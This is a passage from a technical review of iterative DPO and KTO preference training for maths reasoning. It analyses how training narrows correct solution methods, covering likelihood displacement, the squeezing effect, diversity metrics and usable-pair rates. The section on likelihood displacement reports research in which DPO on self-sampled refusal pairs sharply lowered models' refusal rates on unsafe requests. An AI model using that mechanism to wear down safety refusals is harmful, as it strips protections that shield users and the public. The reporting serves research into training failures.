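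| Probability of the method | Missed in 6 samples | Missed in 12 samples | Missed in 30 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 28% | 4% |
| 5% | 74% | 54% | 21% |
| 1% | 94% | 89% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

A method that appears in none of the samples gets no direct support from the loss. Its probability usually falls, because training raises the probability of the correct responses that were sampled, and all the probabilities must add up to one. The next round then samples from a policy that uses the method less. Suppose a method starts at 5% and its probability halves each time it is missed. With 30 samples per round, the chance of missing it in all three rounds is 6.9%, compared with 1.0% if its probability had stayed at 5%. Keeping the original reference model doesn't prevent this, since DPO and KTO compute their losses only on responses in the training data.

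A sampled method must also make it into the training set. Xiong and colleagues drew one correct trajectory at random for each prompt, and about 47% of their first-round trajectories were correct. A correct method sampled 1% of the time would therefore supply about 2% of the winners. Raising $N$ gives more prompts a usable pair but leaves that 2% unchanged.

Chance is more likely to eliminate a method that applies to few problems. In a round of 15,000 pairs, a method that supplies 2% of the winners on every problem appears about 300 times and will not vanish by chance, but one that suits only a handful of problems may never appear.

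Runs that reuse their prompts also accumulate chance differences. If a policy copied the mix of methods among $n$ randomly drawn winners, the probability that two correct responses use different methods would be multiplied, on average, by $1-1/n$ in each round. Geneticists call this genetic drift. With ten winners per prompt, three rounds would remove 27% of this variety, and with a single winner the first round would remove all of it. Real training moves only part of the way towards the sampled mix, so the loss is slower.

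### How pairs divide probability among correct responses

Pairs of a right and a wrong response don't show how probability should be divided among the right responses. The DPO loss approaches zero as the probability of the wrong responses does, whether two right responses end up equally likely or one has nearly all the probability. The division depends on how often each right response appears as a winner and on how training on one response affects the others.

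The four-response example, in which A and B are right and C and D are wrong, shows the effect of frequency. Suppose training can independently adjust each response's logit (the raw score the model converts into a probability). Each DPO pair then raises the winner's logit and lowers the loser's by the same amount. Winners and losers enter the data in proportion to their current probabilities, and a round ends when the log-ratios of winners and losers differ by 2 on average.

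| Rounds completed | A (right) | B (right) | C and D (wrong) | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.599 | 0.344 | 0.057 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.740 | 0.252 | 0.008 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.124 | 0.001 | 7.1 |

A supplies 57% of the winners in the first round and gains more than B, so its share rises to 64% in the second round and 75% in the third. B gains at first and then falls well below its starting point, although it was never rejected in a comparison. After two rounds, 30 samples would include a wrong response for only about one in five of these prompts, so the last row applies only to those that still yield a usable pair.

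Longer training on the same pairs does not remove the imbalance between A and B. If the first round ran indefinitely, the ratio of A to B would approach $(4/3)^{1/\beta}$ times its starting value, which is an 18-fold increase at $\beta=0.1$.

A real model has no separate logit for each response. A step that makes one solution more likely also makes similar solutions more likely, so B gains along with A if they differ only in wording, but may gain nothing if it takes a different approach.

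### The DPO gradient

Differentiating the DPO loss for one pair gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big]$$

Each training step moves against this gradient, so the first term in the brackets raises the winner's log-probability and the second lowers the loser's, both with the same weight. The loss does not fix the level of either one. At $\beta=0.1$, the loss is 0.13 whether the winner's log-probability rises by 10 and the loser's falls by 10, or the winner's falls by 5 and the loser's falls by 25. In the second case, the winner is about 150 times less probable than before training.

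The loser's term comes to dominate the gradient as the loser's probability falls, but it does not grow without limit. Xiong and colleagues rewrite $\nabla\log\pi$ as $\frac{1}{\pi}\nabla\pi$ and argue that the loser's term dominates because $1/\pi$ grows. This explanation is incomplete, since $\nabla\pi$ shrinks at the same time. For a single token with probability $p$, the two effects combine so that the derivative of $\log\pi$ with respect to the token's own logit is $1-p$. This derivative rises towards 1 as a loser's token becomes less likely, and falls towards 0 as a winner's token becomes more likely. If the winner's token has a probability of 0.9 and the loser's has 0.01, the derivatives are 0.1 and 0.99, so the loser's is about ten times larger.

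This imbalance alone cannot lower the winner's probability. With one-token responses and independent logits, a small step on a pair raises the winner's log-probability in proportion to $1-\pi_\theta(y_w|x)+\pi_\theta(y_l|x)$, which is always positive. The winner's probability can fall only if training on the pair also affects it through parameters or text that the winner shares with other responses.

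In preliminary runs with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, Xiong and colleagues saw the model's reasoning collapse after a few steps. Training worked when they used samples from the model itself and lowered the learning rate to $2\times10^{-7}$ or $4\times10^{-7}$. They credit both changes but don't report separate effects for these runs. At step 200 of the third round, the average log-probability was about −166 for winning responses and −350 for losing ones. We can't tell from this single measurement whether the log-probability of the winning responses had fallen.

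### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the likelihood of preferred responses during training. They reproduced it with one-token responses to prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned three models to give the preferred answer, then ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

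| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", "yes" and "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
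| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability shifted harmlessly to other wordings of the preferred one, but when they had similar meanings, some of it shifted to an answer that meant the opposite.

Razin and colleagues trace this to how a language model computes each token's logit, which is by multiplying its internal state by that token's vector. When both responses are one token long, DPO moves the state in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's. Suppose No is the winner and Never the loser, and the vectors are (1, 0) for No, (1, 1) for Never and (−1, −1) for Yes. No minus Never is (0, −1), because their shared component cancels. A step in this direction lowers the logit of Never, leaves that of No unchanged and raises that of Yes. If No, Yes and Never start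 with probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, a step of one unit takes them to 0.75, 0.24 and 0.02. No now leads Never by a wider margin, which lowers the loss, but it has lost probability to Yes.

For longer responses, similarity between the model's internal states matters too. Razin and colleagues measure it with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}=\langle S_w,S_l\rangle-\|S_w\|^2$$

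Here $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sums of the internal states at each token of the winner and the loser, and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. The derivation assumes very small steps and treats the internal states as if training could set them directly. The paper tests the score by training models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat preferences. Groups with higher scores produced larger falls in the winners' log-probabilities, and in the lowest-scoring groups those log-probabilities rose. The amount of text that differed between winner and loser did not predict the falls.

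Pairs sampled from the model being trained can also cause displacement. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe request, labelled refusals as better, and ran DPO. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and they used a reward model's scores to break the tie. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's rankings did not cause the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented it.

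This result limits what on-policy sampling can guarantee, but pairs labelled by final answer differ from pairs of refusals because one response is right and the other wrong. The two responses may still share most of their steps, which would make their internal states similar. Displacement also need not reduce diversity. If the lost probability goes to other correct solutions, the policy might even become more varied.

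### The squeezing effect

The squeezing effect is one reason the lost probability goes to whatever was already most likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits its discovery to Ren and Sutherland (2024). That paper treats the term as a synonym for likelihood displacement, but whether the preferred response loses probability is a separate question from where that probability goes.

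The mechanism follows from how a model turns logits into probabilities. Once two responses diverge, their later tokens follow different text, so a push down on the loser's next token has no matching push up on a winner's token in the same place. If token $l$ is the loser's, a step of size $\varepsilon$ changes the logits there by

$$\Delta z_l=-\varepsilon(1-\pi_l),\qquad \Delta z_j=\varepsilon\,\pi_j\quad\text{for every other token } j$$

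Every other token's logit rises in proportion to its probability, so the most likely of these tokens gains the most. The table shows one large step, with $\varepsilon=1$, for four possible tokens. The loser contains the rare token Z in one case and the common token W in the other.

| Token | Before | After lowering Z | After lowering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.439 |
| X | 0.300 | 0.253 | 0.442 |
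| Y | 0.090 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Z | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Lowering Z frees less than one percentage point of probability, but W gains eight. The rest of W's gain comes from X and Y, neither of which was labelled as wrong. Lowering W instead spreads the probability more evenly.

This explains why the source of the losing responses matters. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that a loser sampled from the current policy is more likely to have a high probability, so pushing it down causes less squeezing. It also tests a remedy called "extend", which adds to the training data before DPO so that the losers are more probable when DPO begins. The other responses then lose probability more slowly. On-policy sampling gives similar protection at the start of a round, but this weakens as training makes those losers rare, until fresh samples in the next round restore it.

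Later papers disagree about the underlying cause of squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, attributes it to "easy negatives", losing responses that still produce a large gradient when the loss on their pair is already small. It treats squeezing as a failure to control that gradient, not as an inherent flaw of preference optimisation. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* attributes squeezing to the push against losing responses, which makes errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. In its analysis, a training method that favours flatter regions reduces the effect.

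Removing the loser's term altogether would probably reduce accuracy. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) examined the two halves of the DPO loss separately and found that, late in training, the loser's term shaped behaviour outside the training distribution. It suggests that this may help explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning. Xiong and colleagues got weak results from imitating only correct responses, which also suggests that the loser's term is useful.

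### The KTO gradient

KTO pushes on each response separately. If $u=\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)$, the gradient for a desirable response is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=-\lambda_D\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$$

For an undesirable response, the sign reverses and $\lambda_U$ replaces $\lambda_D$. At the start of training, $u$ is zero and $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$ is at its maximum of 0.25. A right and a wrong response to the same prompt then push the policy in the same direction as a DPO pair, but with half the weight.

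DPO and KTO begin to behave differently once the policy has moved. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the baseline is zero, and the log-probabilities of a right and a wrong response have fallen by 20 and 42. DPO's weight depends only on the difference of 22, so both responses get a weight of 0.10. KTO gives the right response 0.10 and the wrong one 0.015, so the push to raise the right response has about seven times the weight of the push to lower the wrong one. This follows directly from the loss and is a good reason to expect less displacement from KTO. But once a right response has fallen by 44, the weight KTO gives to raising it is only 5% of its maximum.

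If the baseline $z_0$ rises to 20, the weight on a wrong response that has already fallen by 22 drops from 0.09 to 0.015, which limits how much further training pushes it down. The weight on a right response that has not moved also drops, from 0.25 to 0.10, so correct methods that have gained nothing get less support. The baseline may have little effect in practice. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that its estimate quickly approaches zero if the starting model was already fine-tuned on the same desirable responses.

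Squeezing can still occur with KTO, because it pushes down an undesirable response by changing the logits in the same way as DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that too high a learning rate lowers the implicit rewards of both desirable and undesirable responses. Razin and colleagues leave open whether likelihood displacement occurs with KTO.

Xiong and colleagues only suspect that KTO avoids the fall in winners' probabilities. They reason that right and wrong responses do not arrive in pairs, so the wrong ones do not dominate every batch. This argument is weak for their setup because the data contain equal numbers of each. A random batch of 32 usually contains between 13 and 19 wrong responses, so most batches are close to balanced. The separate weights are a better reason to expect KTO to avoid the fall.

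Ethayarajh and colleagues found that saturation affects accuracy, but they did not test its effect on diversity. When they replaced KTO's value function with one that, like DPO's, does not saturate for badly ranked examples, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 53.5% to 42.5%. With a function that never saturates, the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6% to 6.1%.

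KTO can also learn without pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on a chat dataset using only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. A judge model preferred this model's outputs to the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error are about 3.6 points, so the one-response result does not show that KTO beats DPO.

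In iterative training, this lets KTO use prompts whose sampled responses are all correct. Such prompts provide less than they seem to. If the responses come from the current policy at temperature 1, the average first push is exactly zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]=0$$

Raising every response in proportion to how often it occurs leaves the probabilities unchanged. Any change comes from which responses happened to be sampled, so these prompts can add to the random drift among correct methods. They may become more useful later in a round, when they can offset damage from training on other prompts. Xiong and colleagues' KTO runs do not test this, because they used one correct and one incorrect trajectory per prompt, as for DPO.

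### A one-shot comparison of DPO and KTO

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, measured the diversity of DPO and KTO after a single stage of preference training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. For each of 500 articles, they sampled 16 summaries at temperature 1 and computed semantic diversity as one minus the summaries' average similarity in meaning, measured with a separate model.

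| Training data | Fine-tuning only | Then DPO | Then KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit for both stages | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Reddit and news for fine-tuning, Reddit for preferences | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| News for fine-tuning, Reddit for preferences | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| News summaries by a larger model for both stages | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

KTO kept much more diversity than DPO in the first row and somewhat more in the second. In the first row, their scores for varied wording were nearly the same, at 0.75 for DPO and 0.76 for KTO, so the difference in diversity is mainly in content.

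The learning rates make this comparison hard to interpret. Karouzos and colleagues used $10^{-5}$ for DPO and $8\times10^{-7}$ for KTO, which is about 12 times lower. Ethayarajh and colleagues, however, recommend a rate 2 to 10 times higher for KTO than for DPO. KTO may have preserved diversity only because the lower rate changed the model less.

A judge model compared each summary of a Reddit post with a human-written one, and the win rates help show how far each method moved the model. In the first row, fine-tuning alone won 59.6% of comparisons, KTO 81.1% and DPO 89.9%. KTO thus made about 70% of DPO's gain while losing less than a quarter as much diversity, so a smaller step may not fully explain the difference in diversity loss. In the second row, KTO's win rate was 60.9%, slightly below the 61.6% from fine-tuning alone, so its diversity was unchanged there because the training had little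 effect. In the third row, neither method changed the win rate by more than two points. The low diversity in the last row was already present after fine-tuning on the larger model's summaries.

That leaves one informative comparison, on one model and one task, with unequal learning rates. Each model trained once on a fixed set of preferences, so the comparison does not show what happens over repeated rounds. Xiong and colleagues trained with KTO over several rounds, but they report its accuracy and not its diversity.

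## How to measure diversity and see when it runs short

A policy's responses can become more similar because it has stopped making mistakes, which is the aim of training, or because it has settled on one of several correct solutions. Most measures of diversity fall in both cases, so developers can't tell from a lower score which has happened until they separate the correct responses from the incorrect ones.

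### Losing wrong answers and losing different right ones

For one prompt, the entropy of the policy's responses splits exactly into three terms:

$$H=h(p)+p\,H_{\text{right}}+(1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a correct response, and $h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the uncertainty about whether a response is correct. $H_{\text{right}}$ and $H_{\text{wrong}}$ are the entropies within the correct and incorrect responses. As $p$ approaches 1, the first and third terms shrink to zero regardless of $H_{\text{right}}$. Only a fall in $H_{\text{right}}$ means that the policy's correct responses have become less diverse.

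The table applies this to the earlier example in which A and B are right and C and D are wrong. It compares three ideal updates at $\beta=1$ with three rounds of DPO on sampled pairs.

| | Probability of a right response | $H_{\text{right}}$ | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.700 | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| After three ideal updates | 0.979 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| After three rounds of DPO on sampled pairs | 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

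Total entropy falls a long way in both cases, but $H_{\text{right}}$ falls only in the DPO run, by almost half.

Developers can't compute $H_{\text{right}}$ directly because a real policy has too many possible responses, but they can sort a sample by correctness and measure the variety within each group.

### What each measure misses

Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, averaged over the positions in a response. It takes the least computation of any diversity measure, because generation already produces those probabilities. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that correctness is a property of the whole response, not of any one token, so a model can keep its token entropy high by choosing at random among plausible tokens that lead to invalid reasoning. It can also vary its wording while always using the same method.

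Sequence entropy covers whole responses and equals the average sum of token entropies along a response. At 0.1 nats per token, responses of 1,000 tokens have a sequence entropy of 100 nats, the same as choosing evenly among about $10^{43}$ responses. Many of these could be rewordings of one solution. Invalid responses also vastly outnumber valid ones, so according to *The Illusion of Diversity*, high sequence entropy shows only that probability is widely spread, not that valid reasoning is varied.

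Answer entropy is the entropy of the frequencies of final answers extracted from a set of samples, so it ignores wording. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) and *The Invisible Leash* (2025) both use it to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is online training against an automatic check, and both count all incomplete responses as one answer. If a maths problem has a single right answer, this measure has no $H_{\text{right}}$ term. It therefore falls as accuracy approaches 100% and cannot show whether the policy can still solve the problem by more than one method.

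A model can also have lower token entropy but higher answer entropy on one benchmark than on another. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* reports both measures for a model trained with GSPO, a variant of GRPO. On one maths benchmark, token entropy was 0.087 and answer entropy was 1.64. On another, the model was more certain of each token (token entropy 0.065), but its final answers varied much more (answer entropy 4.88).

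Distinct n-grams measure variety in wording. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and the score is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) warns that the score depends on length, because n-grams have more chances to repeat in a longer text. A policy that starts writing longer solutions will therefore seem less diverse even if nothing else has changed.

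The number of responses matters in the same way. Suppose each correct solution contains one equation, drawn with equal probability from ten possibilities. About 44% of the equations are distinct with 20 correct solutions, but only 28% with 35, even though the policy's distribution over equations is the same.

Embedding distance avoids this bias. A separate model turns each response into a vector, and the score is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. This score does not depend systematically on the number of responses. It is less useful for mathematics because all solutions to a problem share the same topic and many of the same numbers, so two different methods may still have similar vectors.

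Developers can also use a judge model to compare solution methods. *Adapt to Thrive! Adaptive Power-Mean Policy Optimization for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this for eight sampled solutions to each MATH500 problem. The judge scores only the correct solutions as a group, giving 0 for identical logic and phrasing, 1 for the same logic in different words, 2 for slightly different steps and 3 for fundamentally different approaches. This comes closest to measuring the variety that matters, but the score depends on the judge, and one score for the whole group cannot distinguish a group with a single unusual solution from an even mix of approaches.

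Labelling the method of each solution gives a more informative number. If $m_j$ of the $m$ correct responses use method $j$, then

$$1-\sum_j\frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{m(m-1)}$$

estimates the probability that two correct responses use different methods. Unlike the share of distinct equations, its expected value does not change with the number of correct responses, provided there are at least two.

Pass@$k$ shows how a policy's success is spread over problems, but it is a weaker measure of diversity than its common use suggests. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, its pass@$k$ on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$, regardless of how the policy divides $p$ among different methods. A policy with a 50% chance of solving each problem has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@16 of almost 100%, while a policy that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both.

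### The share of prompts with a usable pair

A prompt gives DPO no usable pair if its $N$ responses are all correct or all incorrect. For independent responses, these outcomes have probabilities $p^N$ and $(1-p)^N$, so the probability of getting a pair is

$$U_N(p)=1-p^N-(1-p)^N$$

| Probability of a correct response | 6 samples | 12 samples | 30 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
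| 0.80 | 74% | 93% | 99.9% |
| 0.90 | 47% | 72% | 96% |
| 0.95 | 26% | 46% | 79% |
| 0.99 | 6% | 11% | 26% |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt with $p=0.05$ is as likely to yield a pair as one with $p=0.95$. When errors are very rare, the share of prompts that yield a pair is close to $N(1-p)$, the expected number of wrong responses per prompt, so halving the error rate roughly halves the supply of pairs. With 12 samples per prompt and $p=0.99$, collecting 15,000 pairs takes about 132,000 prompts and 1.6 million responses. At $p=0.5$, it takes about 15,000 prompts and 180,000 responses.

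The surviving pairs also become less reliable as $p$ rises. Suppose the answer check wrongly rejects one correct response in 200, perhaps because of an unusual number format. At $p=0.5$, these mistakes make up 0.5% of the responses labelled incorrect. At $p=0.99$, they make up 33%, and DPO then lowers the probability of a correct response in about one pair in three.

The usable share depends on how accuracy varies across prompts as well as on its average. Xiong and colleagues report that the proportion of correct trajectories rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the last. If every prompt had $p=0.76$, nearly all of them would yield a pair from 30 samples. If three quarters of the prompts had $p=0.99$ and the rest had $p=0.07$, the average would still be 76%, but only 42% of prompts would yield a pair.

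Their data suggest that $p$ varied widely. In the first round, 6 samples covered 60% of the prompts, 12 covered 83.0% and 30 covered 92.5%. If $p$ were 0.47 for every prompt, 6 samples would have covered about 97%, whether "covered" means one correct response or a full pair. If $p$ were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the usable share would average $1-2/(N+1)$, or 71%, 85% and 94% for the three sample sizes. The last two are close to the reported figures.

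With 30 samples per prompt, Xiong and colleagues typically got training examples from most prompts in each round, so any harm from lost diversity must have come mostly from the pairs' content. The shortage was worse in Orca-Math, where, with four samples per problem, at most 48% of the problems could supply a pair in the second round.

KTO can train on prompts with no usable pair, but it cannot make up for the shortage of incorrect responses. At $p=0.99$ with 12 samples per prompt, 20,000 prompts give DPO about 2,270 pairs. The same samples give KTO about 2,400 incorrect responses, which is hardly more. KTO also trains on the correct responses, but their average push on the model starts at zero.

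KTO's weights create a further problem when errors are rare. If there are 19 correct responses for every incorrect one and $\lambda_D$ is 1, the rule that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend sets $\lambda_U$ between about 13 and 19. A correct response that the checker wrongly rejects gets the same large weight as a real error. KTO has a clearer advantage on very hard prompts, where it can learn from wrong responses even if no sample is correct.

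### Diversity over successive rounds

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) measured diversity after each round of training. They used three base models (LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B) and four benchmarks, GSM8K, MATH, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge) and MBPP (short Python programming tasks). They first fine-tuned the models on the benchmark's training problems, then compared three methods. One repeatedly fine-tuned the model on its own correct responses, one ran DPO in every round, and one alternated between the two. In each round, they sampled 50 responses per problem from the current policy at temperature 0.75. They set $\beta$ to 0.3 for DPO but do not state whether they updated the reference model between rounds.

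Accuracy generally rose at first, then levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. The table gives Mistral-7B's best accuracy in any round, in per cent. Choosing the best round by its test score makes all three methods look slightly better than they are.

| Benchmark | After initial fine-tuning | Iterative fine-tuning | Iterative DPO | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 73.4 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 79.6 |
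| GSM8K | 61.8 | 68.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| MATH | 11.6 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 17.6 |
| MBPP | 35.2 | 35.8 | 37.0 | 36.4 |

Across all three models, iterative DPO beat iterative fine-tuning in the eight cases where more than half of the initial policy's sampled responses were correct, and lost in the other four. When correct responses are scarce, both methods depend on finding them, so a shortage of pairs does not explain why DPO lost.

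Wu and colleagues studied diversity in detail only for Mistral-7B. They measured distinct n-grams, embedding distance and the share of distinct equations, separately for correct and incorrect responses. All three measures fell over the rounds, in both groups and with all three methods. Iterative DPO kept slightly more diversity in meaning than iterative fine-tuning. The paper shows these results only as curves, so the exact size of this difference is not available.

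Part of the fall in diversity among correct responses is probably an artefact. As accuracy rises, more of the 50 responses are correct, which lowers the n-gram and equation scores even if the responses are just as varied, and the paper describes no correction for this. Embedding distance does not have this bias, and it fell too. The fall among incorrect responses is more convincing, because there are fewer of them as accuracy rises, which should raise their scores. A five-round run of the alternating method on the much larger LLaMA-2-70B also reduced diversity, and accuracy declined after the fourth round.

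The theory in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) predicts that fine-tuning on a model's own correct solutions makes the most common one dominate, that GRPO lets the balance between correct solutions drift randomly, and that DPO evens out their probabilities. The Mistral-7B curves are consistent with the theory in that DPO preserves more diversity than iterative fine-tuning. However, the diversity of correct responses still fell under DPO, which does not support the prediction that DPO evens out their probabilities. That prediction also conflicts with the DPO run in the four-response example, where A's lead over B grew.

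Wu and colleagues also tested whether later policies had learned to solve new problems. They selected problems that a later policy solved with its most likely response but the initial fine-tuned model did not. They then gave the initial model up to 64 attempts at each, and it solved nearly all of them. Training had thus mostly made existing solutions more likely. This evidence is weak for CommonsenseQA, though, because 64 random guesses among five options would almost certainly include the right one.

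To test generalisation, Wu and colleagues trained on GSM8K and evaluated on the algebra problems in MATH, which have five levels of difficulty. Iterative fine-tuning and the alternating method reduced accuracy on these problems, while iterative DPO raised it. But DPO also widened the accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest levels, and they conclude that it improved on simple problems at the expense of complex ones.

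The gap they measured cannot establish this by itself, because it can widen even when accuracy improves on both the easiest and hardest levels. It is the difference between those two accuracies, divided by the accuracy on the easiest level. If accuracy rose from 40% to 50% on the easiest level and from 10% to 11% on the hardest, the gap would widen from 0.75 to 0.78. They suggest that lower diversity may limit generalisation, but they did not test the link. The 70B model is a partial counterexample, because its accuracy on MATH improved while its diversity fell.

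### Why pass@k can hold steady while diversity falls

The results in two other 2024 papers seem more favourable. Xiong and colleagues sampled from their policies at temperature 0.7 and found that preference training raised pass@$n$ only when $n$ was small. Above 16 samples, the trained policies and the starting model scored about the same on GSM8K and MATH. They conclude that training made good responses more likely without adding new knowledge.

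Wang, Li and Lu (2024), in *Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that one DPO step barely raised pass@1 but clearly improved pass@10. They fine-tuned Flan-T5-Large (about 770 million parameters) on the human-written solutions in GSM8K, sampled five solutions per question at temperature 0.7, and then ran the DPO step with $\beta=0.1$. The model also produced more distinct correct solutions, counted after removing near-duplicates. They conclude that DPO encourages responses that are both high-quality and diverse.

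Neither observation shows that diversity rose. Pass@10 increases whenever the policy becomes more accurate on problems it rarely solves. If $p$ rises from 0.05 to 0.10 on a problem, pass@10 rises from 40% to 65%, even if every correct solution uses the same method. Flan-T5-Large solved only 30.8% of the GSM8K test problems after fine-tuning, so there were many problems it rarely solved. A policy that produces more correct samples also tends to produce more distinct correct solutions, even if its mix of methods stays the same.

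The comparison with pass@1 has another weakness, because Wang and colleagues measured pass@1 on the model's most likely response and pass@10 on random samples. DPO could have made the random samples more accurate while leaving the most likely response almost unchanged.

The three sets of results are compatible. Ten samples is within the range where Xiong and colleagues also saw gains. Wang and colleagues measured a single DPO step, whereas the losses in *Progress or Regress?* built up over several rounds. More importantly, pass@$k$ counts the problems a policy can solve, while the measures in *Progress or Regress?* compare the text of its solutions. A policy that goes from using three methods to using one on every problem loses diversity but can keep the same pass@$k$ at every $k$.

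The pass@$n$ curves stayed level, so the trained policies could still solve about as many problems as the starting model, which limits how much harm the loss of diversity could have done on these tests. Xiong and colleagues write that the diversity of their trajectories fell rapidly because they updated the reference model in every round. They report no diversity metric in the main text or appendices, so we cannot tell from their data how much of this fall was the healthy loss of wrong answers.

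### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent measurements mostly concern online reinforcement learning or a single stage of DPO. They confirm that post-training often narrows a model's responses, but they do not isolate DPO as the cause. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two lines of models, Think and Instruct, through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Think lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning, and Instruct lost most during DPO. DPO slightly raised diversity for Think on three mathematics and coding tasks and for Instruct on GSM8K. The effect of DPO therefore depends on how much diversity remains after earlier training.

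That paper also found that semantic diversity fell while a measure of distinct n-grams held steady or rose, so a developer who logged only n-grams would have missed the collapse. Easy tasks with one dominant solution strategy lost the most diversity. According to the usable-pair formula, easy prompts are also the first to run out of wrong responses.

*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reports that diversity fell during RLVR on measures of wording, logic and meaning, and uses the convergence of a model's responses to a prompt as a clue that the prompt was in its training data. If responses converge more on training prompts, measuring diversity only on those prompts will overstate the loss elsewhere, while using only new prompts will understate the shortage of contrast in the training set.

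Results on the range of solvable problems are less reassuring than the level curves from 2024. *The Invisible Leash* found that RLVR made correct solutions the model could already produce easier to sample, but put more correct solutions out of reach than it brought within reach (a net loss of support). *What pass@k Cannot Measure* compared GRPO with fine-tuning on a model's own correct responses, using the two hardest levels of MATH-500. GRPO scored higher at pass@1 and pass@2, but the difference was not statistically clear from pass@4 onward. No method significantly improved on the starting model, and GRPO led only because its scores had fallen less. Without the starting model's scores, this lead would have looked like a gain in ability.

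Diversity can also fall sharply within a round. *Search-E1* (2026) tracked this in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model learning to answer questions with a search tool. The model was trained with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, rather than DPO. Between steps 60 and 100 of the second round, entropy fell from 86% to 69% of its value at the start of the round. Over the same steps, the average number of different trajectories among five attempts fell from 3.84 to 3.02, and the number of different opening searches fell from 3.28 to 2.44.

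Coverage, which rises with both the accuracy and the variety of the attempts, peaked at 0.71 in that run and then fell to 0.68. A stopping rule based on entropy picked the checkpoint at the peak, although *Search-E1* calls this a useful coincidence. Developers can read entropy during the round, whereas they could measure coverage only after generating the next round's data. A single run does not show that the same entropy threshold would work for DPO.

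### What to log each round

Comparisons between rounds need a fixed set of prompts, a fixed temperature and a fixed number of samples. The set should include both training prompts and prompts that the policy never trains on. For each round, developers should log:

- The number of correct responses to each prompt, from 0 to $N$. These counts give the usable share and separate prompts that have become too easy from prompts that are still too hard.
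- Pass@1 and pass@$k$ at a large $k$, next to the starting policy's scores. If pass@1 rises while pass@$k$ falls below its starting value, some problems have moved out of reach.
- The probability that two correct responses use different methods, on a few hundred prompts. This is the most direct sign of collapse among right answers.
- Embedding distance, separately for correct and incorrect responses.
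- Token entropy and average response length at every checkpoint, as a cheap early warning within the round.
- A hand check of some responses labelled incorrect on prompts that the policy nearly always solves, where labelling mistakes are most concentrated.

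## Choosing the reference model and the KL coefficient

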